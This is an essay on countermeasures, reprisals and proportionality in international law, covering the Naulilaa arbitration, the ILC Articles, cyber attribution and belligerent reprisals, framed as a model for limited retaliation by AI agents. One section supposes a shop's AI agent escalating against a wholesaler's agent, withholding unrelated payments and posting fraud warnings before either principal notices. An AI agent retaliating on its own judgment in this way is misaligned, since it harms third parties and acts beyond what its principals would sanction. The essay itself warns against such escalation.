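# Countermeasures, Reprisals and Proportionality in International Law as Models for Limited Retaliation by AI Agents

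## Why international law allows some retaliation

International law, the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another, lets a wronged state respond, within limits, with an act that would otherwise break those rules. Lawyers now call the peacetime version a countermeasure and the wartime version a belligerent reprisal; older writers used "reprisal" for both. Each is a form of retaliation, in which one party harms another, or withdraws a benefit from it, in response to its conduct. The limits cover what may trigger a response, what the injured state must ask for first, how large the response may be, whom it may affect and when it must end. The classic statement of three of these limits comes from a 1928 arbitration over a shooting at a frontier fort in Africa. Retaliation is bounded when rules fixed in advance determine its trigger, size, targets and duration.

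### The Naulilaa case

In October 1914 Germany was at war and Portugal was neutral. The colony of German South West Africa, now Namibia, was short of food, and the Portuguese authorities in Angola, across its northern border, had banned food exports. The German governor, Seitz, sent a district governor named Schultze-Jena to the border with about twenty men to ask the Portuguese to let a food convoy through and open a postal route to Germany. His party camped by the Cunene river, about 12 kilometres from the Portuguese fort of Naulilaa.

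Accounts of the next three days differ. The most careful is *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (de Meuron, Guex and Fazy, 1928). The three Swiss arbitrators had several hundred pages of testimony, although the four main actors were dead. Schultze-Jena and his officers spoke no Portuguese, and their interpreter, Jensen, barely understood it. On 18 October a Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, ordered the Germans off Portuguese territory. Schultze-Jena had the horses saddled, then changed his mind and agreed to go the next day to explain himself to the regional commander. Through Jensen he understood that the commander was at Naulilaa, but Sereno had meant Cuamato, about 50 kilometres further on.

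The two parties camped side by side that night on friendly terms. As they neared the fort in the morning, Sereno sent a rider ahead to order breakfast. When they arrived, Schultze-Jena found no commander there. Sereno produced his written orders, which Jensen took for a letter that had just arrived, and the Germans mounted to leave. Sereno, who was unarmed, seized Schultze-Jena's bridle. According to every witness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena aimed his carbine and one of his officers drew a pistol. Sereno told his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and two officers died (some accounts add two African attendants), and the Portuguese interned Jensen and a soldier named Kimmel until the end of the war.

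Neither colony contacted the other about the shooting. The German authorities radioed news of an "assassination" to their own posts, and on 31 October German troops destroyed the Portuguese fort at Cuangar. They destroyed four smaller posts in the first half of November. On 18 December a column under Major Franck took Naulilaa and withdrew the next day. The Portuguese garrisons retreated, local peoples rose against colonial rule, and plunder and famine spread over a large region. After the war Portugal claimed compensation under the Treaty of Versailles. Germany replied that its attacks had been lawful reprisals.

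Portugal suspected Schultze-Jena of preparing an invasion, and Germany accused Sereno of laying an ambush. The arbitrators believed neither claim. They reasoned that a senior official who spoke no Portuguese and travelled with a baggage train would not have been sent to spy, and that it would have been odd for Sereno to urge his guests to bring their bedding if he meant to kill them an hour's ride away. The arbitrators attributed the deaths to mistranslation, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena and a gesture that Sereno could take for a threat.

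That finding was enough to decide the case. A lawful reprisal requires a prior breach of international law, as Germany itself accepted, and the arbitrators found none. Portugal had also acted lawfully in interning Jensen and Kimmel, since a neutral state may disarm and intern belligerents who enter its territory under arms. Germany also complained that Portugal had expelled its vice-consul, Schoess, but he was still in his post on 28 November. By then five of the six attacks were over, and the Germans had long since decided on the sixth.

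The arbitrators nonetheless gave two further grounds, either of which would have been enough. One was the lack of a prior demand, meaning a call on the wrongdoer to stop and repair the harm. Germany argued that its radio messages, sent uncoded over several nights, amounted to one. The arbitrators replied that news passed between officials was not a demand on another state, and that the Portuguese seemed never to have heard the messages. Seitz said he had feared for the life of any envoy, but the arbitrators thought he could easily have sent one under escort with a letter.

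The other ground was proportion. Legal writers had until recently agreed that a reprisal must bear some proportion to the offence, but a few of the newer ones had dropped the requirement. The arbitrators did not settle the disagreement. They wrote that even if the law did not require a reprisal to be roughly proportionate to the offence, it would still prohibit reprisals "hors de toute proportion avec l'acte qui les a motivées" (out of all proportion to the act that prompted them). They found that six attacks in response to one incident were evidently disproportionate. This test rules out gross excess but does not help a government choose between two moderate responses, so later tribunals had to look for a more precise one.

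In 1930 the tribunal set the damages at 48,226,468.30 gold marks, but Portugal never collected them as a separate payment. A second tribunal held, in the United Nations' *Execution of German-Portuguese Arbitral Award of June 30th, 1930* (1933), that the Young Plan, the general settlement of Germany's war reparations, already covered the claim. That ruling came more than eighteen years after the attacks, and Portugal had a court to go to only because Germany had lost the First World War and signed a treaty that created the court.

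### Self-help where nobody enforces the law

Portugal's long wait helps explain why the law tolerates retaliation. Inside a country, a person whose neighbour steals a bicycle may not take the neighbour's lawnmower until the bicycle is returned, because police and courts exist to handle the theft. States have no police above them, and a court can usually hear a dispute between them only if both have agreed to it. Wampach (2020), in *Armed Reprisals from Medieval Times to 1945*, attributes the institution of reprisals to this absence of a supreme authority. Enforcement falls to the states themselves, which lawyers call self-help.

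The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, took the same view in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility (the ILC Articles). Its commentary, published in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, called countermeasures "a feature of a decentralised system" through which injured states try to vindicate their rights. The reasoning is probably that if a state had to honour every promise to a neighbour that was breaking its own, the neighbour would keep the benefits of the agreement without meeting its obligations. Letting the injured state withhold something in return gives the neighbour a reason to comply again.

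The Union army made an early case for wartime retaliation during the American Civil War. In April 1863 it issued the *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States in the Field*, known as the Lieber Code after its drafter, the jurist Francis Lieber. Under Article 27, the law of war can no more do without retaliation than the law of nations can, because a "reckless enemy often leaves to his opponent no other means of securing himself" against further outrages. Article 28 forbids retaliation out of mere revenge and requires commanders to investigate carefully first, because unjust or hasty retaliation drives both sides step by step away from the rules that soften war. The governor of South West Africa would have failed the Article 28 test too. The Germans decided on the Franck expedition nine days after the shooting, with Jensen and Kimmel in Portuguese custody and without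 having asked the Portuguese for their version.

Self-help is flawed because each state judges its own case and only a strong state can do much to enforce its judgment. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded the coast of Venezuela. A British memorandum that Wampach reproduces conceded that such measures were in essence acts of war, which Venezuela would be entitled to treat as war. It added that doing so was plainly not in Venezuela's interest, since a "petty State" faced powers of overwhelming strength.

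Between the world wars, lawyers argued over whether states still had an excuse for self-help. Nikolaos Politis, a Greek jurist, wrote in 1924 that a state which seizes territory to secure a debt whose existence and amount it has itself proclaimed is practising legal anarchy. He thought this tolerable in a world without organisation, but not among members of the new League of Nations. Two doctoral theses of the early 1930s, by Alfred Müller and André Haumant, concluded that states still needed reprisals. Wampach attributes this to the League's lack of an effective way to make states obey the law. Both camps assumed that the case for self-help weakens as collective enforcement improves, but they disagreed about how far it had improved. The UN Charter of 1945 later barred states from using armed force to redress past wrongs and left the peaceful means in place.

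### Five kinds of response

People tend to use the word "retaliation" for several different responses, which a running example can help distinguish. Suppose state B's coastguard seizes ten fishing boats from state A, in breach of a treaty that lets them fish there, and holds the crews. A is the injured state and B is the responsible state.

A might recall its ambassador and cancel its voluntary development aid to B. This is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response. A owed B neither the ambassador nor the aid, so it could have withdrawn both even without the seizure. The Naulilaa arbitrators likewise considered the expulsion of Schoess an unfriendly act at worst, which Germany could protest through diplomats but could not answer with troops.

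Suppose instead that A has promised B's airline landing rights under a separate treaty. A demands the release of the boats, B refuses, and A closes its airports to the airline. This would ordinarily be a breach, but it is lawful as a countermeasure, a non-forcible and otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to bring the responsible state back to compliance. Under the Commission's commentary to Article 22 of the ILC Articles, which appears in the United Nations' *Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, A's promise on landing rights stays in force, but breaking it is not wrongful while the conditions for countermeasures hold. When B frees the boats and makes good the damage, A must let the planes land again. A also may not close its airports to state C to put pressure on B. On this point the Commission relied on the *Cysne* award of 1930, in which the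 tribunal refused to let Germany excuse its conduct towards neutral Portugal as a reprisal for what another state had done.

If A's navy shells the coastguard's harbour a month later, A has carried out an armed reprisal, which is force used outside an ongoing war in response to an earlier wrong. The German attacks in Angola fall into this category because Germany and Portugal were not at war until March 1916. Most lawyers hold that the UN Charter forbids all armed reprisals, however small the attack or serious the provocation.

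Self-defence can look like a reprisal, and Wampach distinguishes the two by timing. Self-defence is an immediate reaction to an attack that is under way or about to begin, whereas a reprisal answers a wrong that is already complete. If B's warships open fire on A's naval base and A's guns fire back, A is acting in self-defence. If A waits until B's ships are back in port and then sinks them at anchor, it will have to argue that the attack was still going on or that another was coming. Governments have a strong incentive to argue this, since the Charter allows self-defence and forbids armed reprisals.

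Suppose the quarrel becomes a war, and B's infantry begin to attack in A's uniforms, which the laws of war forbid. A warns B to stop, B continues, and A sends its own soldiers into battle in B's uniforms until B stops. This is a belligerent reprisal, a wartime act that would otherwise break the laws of war and that A justifies by the enemy's earlier breach. A could not respond by shooting prisoners, because the Geneva Conventions prohibit all reprisals against them.

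The 1928 Naulilaa arbitrators wrote of *représailles* throughout. The Commission preferred "countermeasures" for peaceful retaliation because "reprisals" had come to suggest force, but it still cites Naulilaa as authority for countermeasures. The arbitrators drew up their conditions to judge a series of armed raids. Such raids are now unlawful even if they meet the conditions, and states apply the conditions mostly to suspending treaties and closing markets.

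### Two meanings of proportionality

"Proportionality" causes more confusion than any of these labels because international law uses it for two separate tests. The first, the proportionality of a response, measures the size of the response against the injury already suffered and the gravity of the wrong, as in comparing six destroyed posts with three deaths.

Proportionality in attack is a rule of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It applies to every attack, whether or not the enemy has broken any rule, and forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage he anticipates. The test depends on the attack's expected effects and not on past wrongs, so a commander may not kill more civilians because the enemy has killed many.

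An act can satisfy either the rule on attacks or the test for responses without satisfying the other. During the war between A and B, a strike on B's main fuel depot that kills one night watchman may well satisfy the rule on attacks, even though B did nothing to provoke it. If A responds to the seizure of ten fishing boats by cancelling every treaty it has with B, it kills or injures no civilians but still fails the test for responses. In public arguments about wars, people often confuse the two and compare the two sides' death tolls as if that settled whether a particular strike was lawful.

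### The same problem for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions with limited human direction, on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. A shop's agent might order stock from a wholesaler's agent, pay in advance and receive two thirds of the goods. If the shop's agent never responds to a wrong, the wholesaler learns that short deliveries go unpunished and can repeat the trick on every shop that uses the same software. If the agent responds without limits, for example by withholding payment on unrelated contracts and posting fraud warnings across every marketplace, a wholesaler whose warehouse had simply miscounted sees an unprovoked attack and hits back. A similar escalation happened on the Angolan frontier in 1914, when a mistranslation led to six attacks without any inquiry. Software agents can escalate this way before either principal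 notices the missing goods. The conditions in the Naulilaa award address both risks, exploitation and feuding. But the law accepts self-help because states have nobody to turn to, whereas a shop that receives two thirds of its order can usually complain to the marketplace or sue.

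## What may trigger retaliation, and for what purpose

Before state A closes its airports to B's airline over the ten fishing boats, it must be sure that B has already broken an obligation it owes to A. The men who boarded the boats must have been acting for B, rather than being smugglers in coastguard uniforms. A's aim must be to get the boats released and the damage paid for, because international law does not let one state punish another.

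### A wrong that has already happened

Article 49 of the ILC Articles allows countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. In *Countermeasures*, its commentary on the article, the International Law Commission called the earlier wrong "a fundamental prerequisite". It relied on a 1997 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, about a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had refused to finish its share, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. The Court held that a countermeasure must respond to "a previous international wrongful act of another State". At a 1930 conference in The Hague, every state that replied on the point had already called a prior wrong indispensable.

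Except in self-defence, a state therefore may not take countermeasures merely because it fears a wrong. If A's spies report that B plans to seize the boats next month, A may protest, keep its fleet in port or cancel its aid, but it may not close its airports in advance. Nor may a state take countermeasures against an act that is offensive but lawful. If B doubles a harbour fee that no treaty limits, B has breached no obligation, so A can respond only with retorsion.

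The retaliating state also has to prove the breach, which can be hard. In 2002 Mexico began to tax soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American producers of corn syrup. When one of them, Corn Products International, sued, Mexico defended the tax as a response to the United States, which it accused of keeping out Mexican sugar in breach of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The tribunal called a prior breach "an absolute precondition" of any countermeasure. But the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether it had broken the agreement, and in 2008 it rejected Mexico's defence as unproven.

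In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to object if its northern neighbour, with which it disputed the name Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 it objected to the neighbour's admission to NATO. The neighbour sued, and Greece argued, among other defences, that its objection was a countermeasure against earlier breaches. In its 2011 judgment, the ICJ rejected nearly all of the alleged breaches. It found that the neighbour's school textbooks did not prove a failure to prohibit hostile propaganda, that its government had made efforts to protect Greek diplomats in Skopje, and that Greece had not shown that renaming an airport broke the agreement. The only breach it found was that the neighbour's army had used a symbol banned by the agreement in 2004, which it stopped doing that same year after Greece complained.

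### Whose act it was

Greece knew which state it was accusing, but in cyberspace identifying the responsible state is often the hardest part. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Investigators who trace malware to particular servers are making a technical attribution. A foreign minister who blames another government at a press conference is making a political attribution, often based on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Legal attribution assigns the act to a state under Articles 4 to 11 of the ILC Articles. A countermeasure requires legal attribution, so the minister's accusation is not enough to justify one.

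A state is responsible for its officials' acts even when they disobey orders. If an officer in B's military cyber command uses official systems to shut down A's power grid without orders, the act is still B's, but B is not responsible if he uses his access to steal money for himself. Most cyber operations come from people outside government. Article 5 covers a company that domestic law empowers to exercise public authority. For freelance hackers, Article 8 requires that the state instructed, directed or controlled them, and in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States the ICJ set the standard at "effective control". Merely tolerating a patriotic hacking group does not meet that standard. Chen and colleagues expect AI and automated tools to make attribution harder, because an operation that runs with little or no human intervention hides the human decision that lawyers look for.

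A response that A aims only at B may still hurt others. A travel company that goes bankrupt when the flights stop has no legal complaint unless A owed something to the company itself, which can be hard to decide. In a case about a Mexican tax, the Corn Products tribunal held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States could not take away. A tribunal hearing two other companies' claims over the same tax disagreed, holding that Mexico owed the obligations at issue to the other governments rather than to investors.

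### Judging one's own case

A state needs no advance approval to take countermeasures, but in the International Law Commission's view it "acts at its peril" and becomes the wrongdoer if it has misjudged the original act. In 1978, a tribunal hearing an air-traffic dispute between the United States and France wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". Read alone, this suggests that a sincere belief in the other side's guilt is enough. The Commission rejected that reading because France had in fact broken the air agreement and the tribunal never said that a mistaken belief would have been enough.

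American military doctrine keeps the Lieber Code's requirement of a careful inquiry before any reprisal in war, because the injured side often cannot tell whether the enemy broke the law. A bombardment that kills civilians may be a crime, a reasonable mistake made in good faith, or a lawful attack on a target important enough to justify the deaths. People who see the damage afterward do not know what the commander expected. Investigators therefore have to find out what stood beside the ruined houses and what the attacker could have known about the site.

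Even a careful inquiry can fail when somebody has planted the evidence. *Scenario 21*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a hypothetical case. One state's intelligence service deletes critical files at another state's national grid control centre. Power fails in places, and online government services go down in some regions for about a week. The attacker has built the malware from code and tools that point to its rival, a third state, and the victim's own intelligence services confirm the false lead. The victim publicly denounces the third state and knocks out electricity across that whole country.

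The victim is responsible for the second blackout. Responsibility depends on what happened, not on what the victim believed, and the ILC Articles do not list mistake of fact among the circumstances that excuse a breach. According to CCDCOE, a state that retaliates against the wrong party commits a wrongful act even if it attributed the first attack by a reasonable standard. The attacker is responsible for the damage to the victim's grid but not for the blackout in the third state. It did not assist the victim, which did not know what was happening, and it did not control or coerce the victim. CCDCOE's lawyers also find that tricking another state into an unlawful act does not at present break any separate rule.

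Courts generally want "clear and convincing evidence" of the original wrong, though the standard is unsettled, and the retaliating state bears the burden of proof. Such evidence might persuade a court, but it would not protect the state if the accusation later proved false. This seems harsh on a government that investigated carefully, but excusing it would be harsher on the third state, which would have lost its electricity and have no claim against the government that cut it off. The strict rule still has a drawback, because the deceiver gets its rival attacked and the victim must pay for the damage. In the scenario, the victim also skipped the prior demand, which would have given the third state a chance to deny the accusation.

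### Inducement and punishment

Article 49 permits countermeasures only to get the responsible state to stop the wrong and make reparation. The wrong need not be ongoing. If B releases the boats but refuses to pay for the spoiled catch, A may keep its airports closed to obtain the money. The Commission reasoned that if countermeasures had to end with the wrong, a state could make itself immune by finishing its wrongful act quickly. Once B has released the boats and paid, A could hardly keep the airports closed just because B had not apologised.

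Since the aim is to restore the old relationship, the injured state should, as far as possible, choose measures it can undo. A can reopen an airport it has closed or unfreeze the airline's bank account. If it confiscates the money and spends it, the loss begins to look like a penalty, and the Commission wrote that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. The Commission accepted that some harmless-looking measures are also irreversible. If a state withholds notice of an activity from its neighbour, for example, giving notice is of no use once the activity is over.

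Governments seldom say they are acting out of revenge, so courts infer a government's purpose from its actions. In the Greek case, timing was enough. The only proven breach had ended in 2004, so an objection made in 2008 could not have been meant to end it. Greece later argued that the objection was a countermeasure, but Judge Simma was convinced that nobody responsible in Athens had seen it that way at the time (*Separate opinion of Judge Simma*).

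In the other case over Mexico's soft drink tax, the tribunal looked at what Mexican lawmakers had said when they passed it. The law did not mention a countermeasure, and the legislative record referred only briefly to the sugar dispute with the United States. Mexico's Supreme Court had ruled in 2002 that Congress meant to protect the domestic sugar industry. International panels had also just struck down Mexico's earlier duties on American corn syrup, which made the tax look like a replacement for them. The tribunal accepted that a tax might serve both to protect an industry and to induce another state to comply with its obligations, but it wanted substantial evidence from the time of the second purpose and found too little.

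The size of a response is also evidence of its purpose. In the Commission's view, a clearly disproportionate measure may show that the state was punishing, because it did more than it needed to obtain compliance. These tests don't depend on a government's private feelings. If A is furious with B but sends a demand, chooses a reversible measure and lifts it when the boats return, a court will find the purpose lawful. The rule works mainly against governments that find a legal reason for their conduct afterward.

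### Answering a lawful response

If A has met all the conditions, B may not retaliate for the closed airports. Lawyers call such retaliation a counter-reprisal, and the ban on it follows from the prior-wrong rule. The *Cysne* tribunal held in 1930, in a passage that the United Nations commentary quotes, that reprisals are defensible only when provoked by an act "likewise contrary to that law". A valid countermeasure is not wrongful, so although B's airline is losing money, B's remedy is to release the boats. If A goes on to seize and sell B's aircraft, however, the excess is itself a wrong, and B may have grounds to respond to it.

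The ban works as long as both sides agree about who broke the law first. Suppose the fishing treaty covers waters up to a line on an old chart, and B believes the boats had crossed it. To B, the seizure was ordinary policing and the airport closure was the first wrong, so B suspends A's shipping rights in reply. A regards this as a forbidden counter-reprisal and adds new measures. Each government applies the same rule in good faith, and each concludes that it may hit back and the other may not. The third state in the cyber scenario is in a worse position because it knows it is innocent. It sees the blackout as an unprovoked attack, while the victim will see any answer to the blackout as a second offence.

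A tribunal can decide which state is right, but usually long after the exchange. Article 50 therefore forbids a state to suspend, as a countermeasure, any procedure the two have agreed on for settling the dispute. The Commission took "the dispute" to include both the original wrong and the lawfulness of the response, so a single arbitration could rule on both the chart and the airports. States that never agreed on such a procedure have to negotiate or wait for one side to give up.

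### Enforcing the law or restoring equality

In war, too, most lawyers say that the purpose of retaliation must be to induce compliance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its study of customary humanitarian law, holds that a party may take reprisals "only for the purpose of inducing the adversary to comply with the law". Francesco Romani, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, thinks this misdescribes what reprisals do. He set out his alternative in *Belligerent Reprisals from Enforcement to Reciprocity* (2024) and summarised it in *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict*, a November 2025 post for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy.

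In the war between A and B, B's infantry attack in A's uniforms. On the enforcement view, A copies the trick to make B give it up, while on Romani's view A does so mainly because B's breach has given B an advantage and A wants both armies to fight under the same rules again. Romani concludes from the statements and conduct of warring parties that they also retaliate to punish, to make a breach stop and to clarify which rules apply. An army that hits one kind of target in reply and leaves another alone may be hinting that both sides should spare the second. Over a long war, the two sides learn to read such hints.

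Writers in the enforcement school accept mixed motives. Frits Kalshoven and Christopher Greenwood, two of the main writers on reprisals, allow a belligerent to have several aims as long as its primary concern is to induce compliance. Romani objects that this assumes the law is settled, when the two sides often disagree about what a rule means or whether it applies. He also asks which rules reprisals are supposed to uphold. If they uphold all of humanitarian law, they would enforce treaties against states that never joined them. If they uphold only the rules that bind both sides, reprisals meant to protect humanitarian law could end up reducing the protection people have.

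Romani's account of motives is convincing, but motives do not settle what the law should accept as a justification, and not all of his examples support him. In the spring of 2025, Russia and Ukraine both described attacks as "symmetrical responses", which sounds like a claim to equality. But Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, warned during its conflict with Israel that it would fire on towns it had so far spared if Israeli strikes kept killing Lebanese civilians. This was a demand backed by a threat, which fits the enforcement school's view just as well. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist, doubts that equality has to involve retaliation at all. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), he points to the regular prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side answers restraint with restraint.

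The disagreement matters most for when retaliation should end. On the enforcement view, A must go back to its own uniforms as soon as B does. It should arguably do so sooner if B will plainly never give way, since the reprisal then no longer serves its one permitted purpose. If the purpose is equality, B's persistence becomes a reason for A to continue, and both armies could wear each other's uniforms for the rest of the war with neither gaining anything. Romani says that his reading would not suspend or terminate key humanitarian rules, and in the closing post of the Lieber Institute's *Belligerent Reprisals Series* he denies that he is defending reprisals. Still, the idea of equality seems to offer no reason to end matched breaches. His theory does offer a way out that the enforcement view neglects, because A and B might agree on what the rule about uniforms requires and stop signalling.

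It also breaks with the interwar lawyers' assumption about enforcement. Romani expects much of the demand for reprisals to remain even with better courts and inquiries, because they do not negotiate equal terms. He would add channels through which enemies can discuss what the rules mean while they are still fighting.

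## Demand, notice, authority to decide and ending the response

Romani wants enemies to keep talking while they fight. In peacetime, an injured state must already talk to the wrongdoer before it retaliates. Suppose B seizes A's ten fishing boats on 1 March. Under the ILC Articles, A must first call on B to release the boats and pay for the damage. A must then tell B that it has decided to close its airports to B's airline, and offer to negotiate. A may turn the planes away only after taking these steps. It must reopen the airports once B has complied, or sooner if B frees the boats and a court takes up the rest of the dispute.

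### The call to comply

Article 43 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which reproduces the ILC Articles, requires an injured state to give the other state notice of its claim. The injured state may also specify what the wrongdoer should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take. These details are optional but sensible, because a government told to "release the boats and pay for the catch" knows what will end the dispute. Under Article 52, the injured state may not take countermeasures until it has called on the other state to meet its obligations.

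According to Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, the call has no set form or strict timetable. A diplomatic note is enough, and a general public condemnation may be, as long as it covers the wrong that the countermeasures respond to. A state can also rely on its earlier protests against a continuing breach, or on a collective protest such as the General Assembly's 2022 condemnation of Russia's aggression against Ukraine. The German radio messages after Naulilaa would probably not meet even this loose standard.

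James Crawford, who prepared the final drafts of the ILC Articles as special rapporteur, derived the requirement of a demand from the purpose of countermeasures. A can hardly claim that it needed to put pressure on B if it never asked B to comply. B's government may not know that one of its coastguard captains took the boats, and a letter may be enough to get them released. Or B may believe that the boats crossed the treaty line, and a letter gives it a chance to produce its chart before A does something for which it may owe compensation.

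In 1992 an earlier special rapporteur, Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, reviewed past incidents and found that in the overwhelming majority, the injured state had called on the wrongdoer to comply before it acted, even when it was in a hurry. The exceptions included some sudden freezes of assets. He explained these by noting that the two states were already in an open dispute and had exchanged accusations, so a further demand would have been superfluous. He concluded that customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, requires a demand even in urgent cases. His explanation preserves the rule partly by weakening it, because if an exchange of accusations counts as a demand, a state in an open dispute will seldom fail to make one.

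### Notice, negotiation and urgent measures

Besides the demand, which concerns what B has done, Article 52 requires A to give notice of what it is about to do and to offer to negotiate. The International Law Commission wanted the target to have a chance to reconsider once it knew the consequences of refusing. A can send the demand and the notice close together or even at the same time, and after long negotiations it will usually have made its demand already.

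A may skip the notice and the offer, though not the demand, when it needs to take "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission gave the example of a wrongdoer that withdraws its money from banks in the injured state. If A announces on Monday that it will freeze the airline's accounts on Tuesday, the accounts will be empty by then. A may freeze them first and tell B afterwards. The rights A may preserve include the right to take countermeasures, so the exception protects A's leverage as well as its claim to the boats. Closing the airports would seldom qualify, because a few days' warning does not help B avoid the closure.

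States disagree about whether customary law requires the notice and the offer to negotiate. During the drafting, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and several others rejected a strict duty to do either in advance. One objection was that a compulsory offer of talks would push states towards one way of settling disputes, when they are free to choose among several. Another was that a state may still be owed reparation long after any urgency has passed, by a wrongdoer that refuses to talk. The tribunal in the Air Services arbitration between the United States and France asked only that countermeasures be "accompanied by a genuine effort at resolving the dispute", which would allow the effort to come afterwards.

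Dias proposes a middle position, under which a state should normally give notice and offer talks first. It may skip both, even when the matter is not urgent, if they would defeat the measure's purpose and the dispute can still be settled peacefully. This position fits state practice better than the text of Article 52 does. But it also lets the injured state decide whether a warning would spoil its plan. A government that prefers surprise will usually decide that it would, so the target can count on no warning except the demand.

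### Suspending and ending countermeasures

Suppose B releases the boats in April but disputes the bill, and the two governments go to arbitration. A must suspend the airport closure "without undue delay", which allows it a little time to make arrangements. Article 52 requires this only when the wrong has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. Such a tribunal can normally order provisional measures to protect a party's rights until judgment, so A can ask for these instead of applying its own pressure.

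The tribunal must already exist, so if A and B have agreed to arbitrate but have not yet appointed the arbitrators, A may keep its airports closed. A debate in the UN Security Council does not trigger suspension, because the Council is a political body. A claim against B by the company that owns the boats does not trigger it either. If B fails to appear, ignores an interim order or rejects the final award, A may close the airports again. Without that exception, B could start a case just to get its planes flying.

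If B goes to court but keeps the boats, most states and scholars accept that A may continue its countermeasures. Dias would still judge such cases one by one, asking, for example, whether B could exploit the court's delays and whether compulsory proceedings would make the dispute worse.

Article 53 requires A to end its response entirely once B has stopped the wrong and made reparation. The Commission thought the other articles already implied this rule, but considered it important enough to state separately. Retaliation can easily continue after the wrong has been put right. A's own airline may benefit from having no competitor on the route, and ministers who made a show of announcing the closure may not want to announce its end.

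The harder problem is deciding whether the wrongdoer has complied. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, had banned beef from cattle treated with certain hormones, and the United States and Canada had retaliated against European goods. The Europeans changed their law and said they now complied. They cited Article 52 to argue that the retaliation had to stop while the World Trade Organization (WTO) considered the case. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument and held that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has fully complied. The state that broke the rule first can therefore still face retaliation while its compliance is in doubt. That seems fair, but it gives the retaliating state a reason to keep finding fault with the other's attempts to comply.

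A can stop promptly only if it has chosen a measure that it can undo. The Commission took Article 49's preference for reversible measures from the law of treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must do nothing to prevent its revival. In the case about the Danube dams, the ICJ accepted that a countermeasure must be reversible but did not decide whether the diversion of the river was, because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. Reversibility also limits the harm from a mistake. If the old chart turns out to favour B, A will owe compensation for some cancelled flights, a smaller harm than if it had sold the airline's aircraft.

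### Warning and command in war

The procedure for belligerent reprisals is shorter and stricter. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set it out in its 2007 judgment on Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader who had defended rocket attacks on Zagreb as retaliation. A belligerent may resort to reprisals only after all other means have failed, including a formal warning that the enemy has ignored. The decision must come from the highest political or military level, and the reprisals must stop as soon as they have ended the breach that provoked them. In its Kupreškić judgment of 2000, the tribunal had already ruled out decisions by local commanders. The United Kingdom's reservation to a 1977 treaty on the laws of war also requires a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government.

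When B's infantry attack in A's uniforms, A must therefore try milder remedies before it does the same. It could protest through a neutral embassy, publish its evidence or put captured offenders on trial. B's high command may not have ordered the deception and may already be punishing the officer who did. The warning gives B time to say so, and keeps A from retaliating for a breach that B is already correcting. The tribunal listed no exception for urgent cases, whereas the ILC Articles let a state freeze a bank account before giving notice.

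A battalion commander who has just lost forty men to soldiers in his own army's uniform has both the motive and the means to retaliate at once. But he sees only his own stretch of front, and does not know whether other units have reported the same trick or whether B has replied to a protest. The general staff can find out, and some of his anger may have cooled by the time the question has gone up the chain of command and come back. If A carries out a reprisal, B is also likely to respond against A's whole army, so the people responsible for the whole army should decide whether to take that risk. The drawback of the rule is that A's soldiers remain exposed to the trick while they wait for an answer.

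The rules for ending a response also differ in war. A state wronged in peacetime may maintain countermeasures until it receives compensation. Under the tribunal's wording, a reprisal must stop when the enemy's breach stops, even if the enemy has paid nothing. A single atrocity that is over and unlikely to recur would therefore not justify a reprisal, however grave it was, though courts can still try the people who committed it.

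The ILC Articles do not specify which official must decide on a countermeasure. This probably mattered little when countermeasures meant suspending a treaty or closing an airport, since no junior officer could do either alone. But one trained person with the right access may be able to carry out a cyber operation.

### Speed and secrecy in cyber operations

From April to June 2022, attackers hit Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Tax and customs systems stopped, exporters lost millions of dollars, teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million. Costa Rica refused to pay, declared a national emergency and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain.

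Dias uses the case to test the rules. If a state had directed the groups, or had failed in a legal duty to stop them, Costa Rica could have disabled the attackers' servers as a countermeasure. Article 52 would have required it to call on that state first to end the attacks. The attacks went on for weeks, so making that demand in the first few days would have done the country little harm. Some attacks are faster, and critics of the requirement say that malware can do its damage before diplomats have drafted a demand, when disabling it is no longer any use.

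Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to notice and demands. Closing A's airports hurts B's airline just as much if A announces it first, but if A announces that it will enter a particular network in B, B can disconnect the machines or repair the flaw that A planned to use, and A may lose a tool that took years to build. Even from a bare demand, B learns that A has discovered the intrusion and whom A blames.

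Dias replies that the existing rules are flexible enough. A can demand an end to the intrusion without describing its own plans, and in an urgent case it can act immediately afterwards. An earlier draft of Article 52 suggested as much. This solves the secrecy problem but removes most of the protection the demand was meant to give. A government that loses its power grid one minute after receiving a demand has had no chance to show that somebody else planted the evidence. Cyber operations are easy to disguise, so the victim has more need than usual to hear the accused state's answer.

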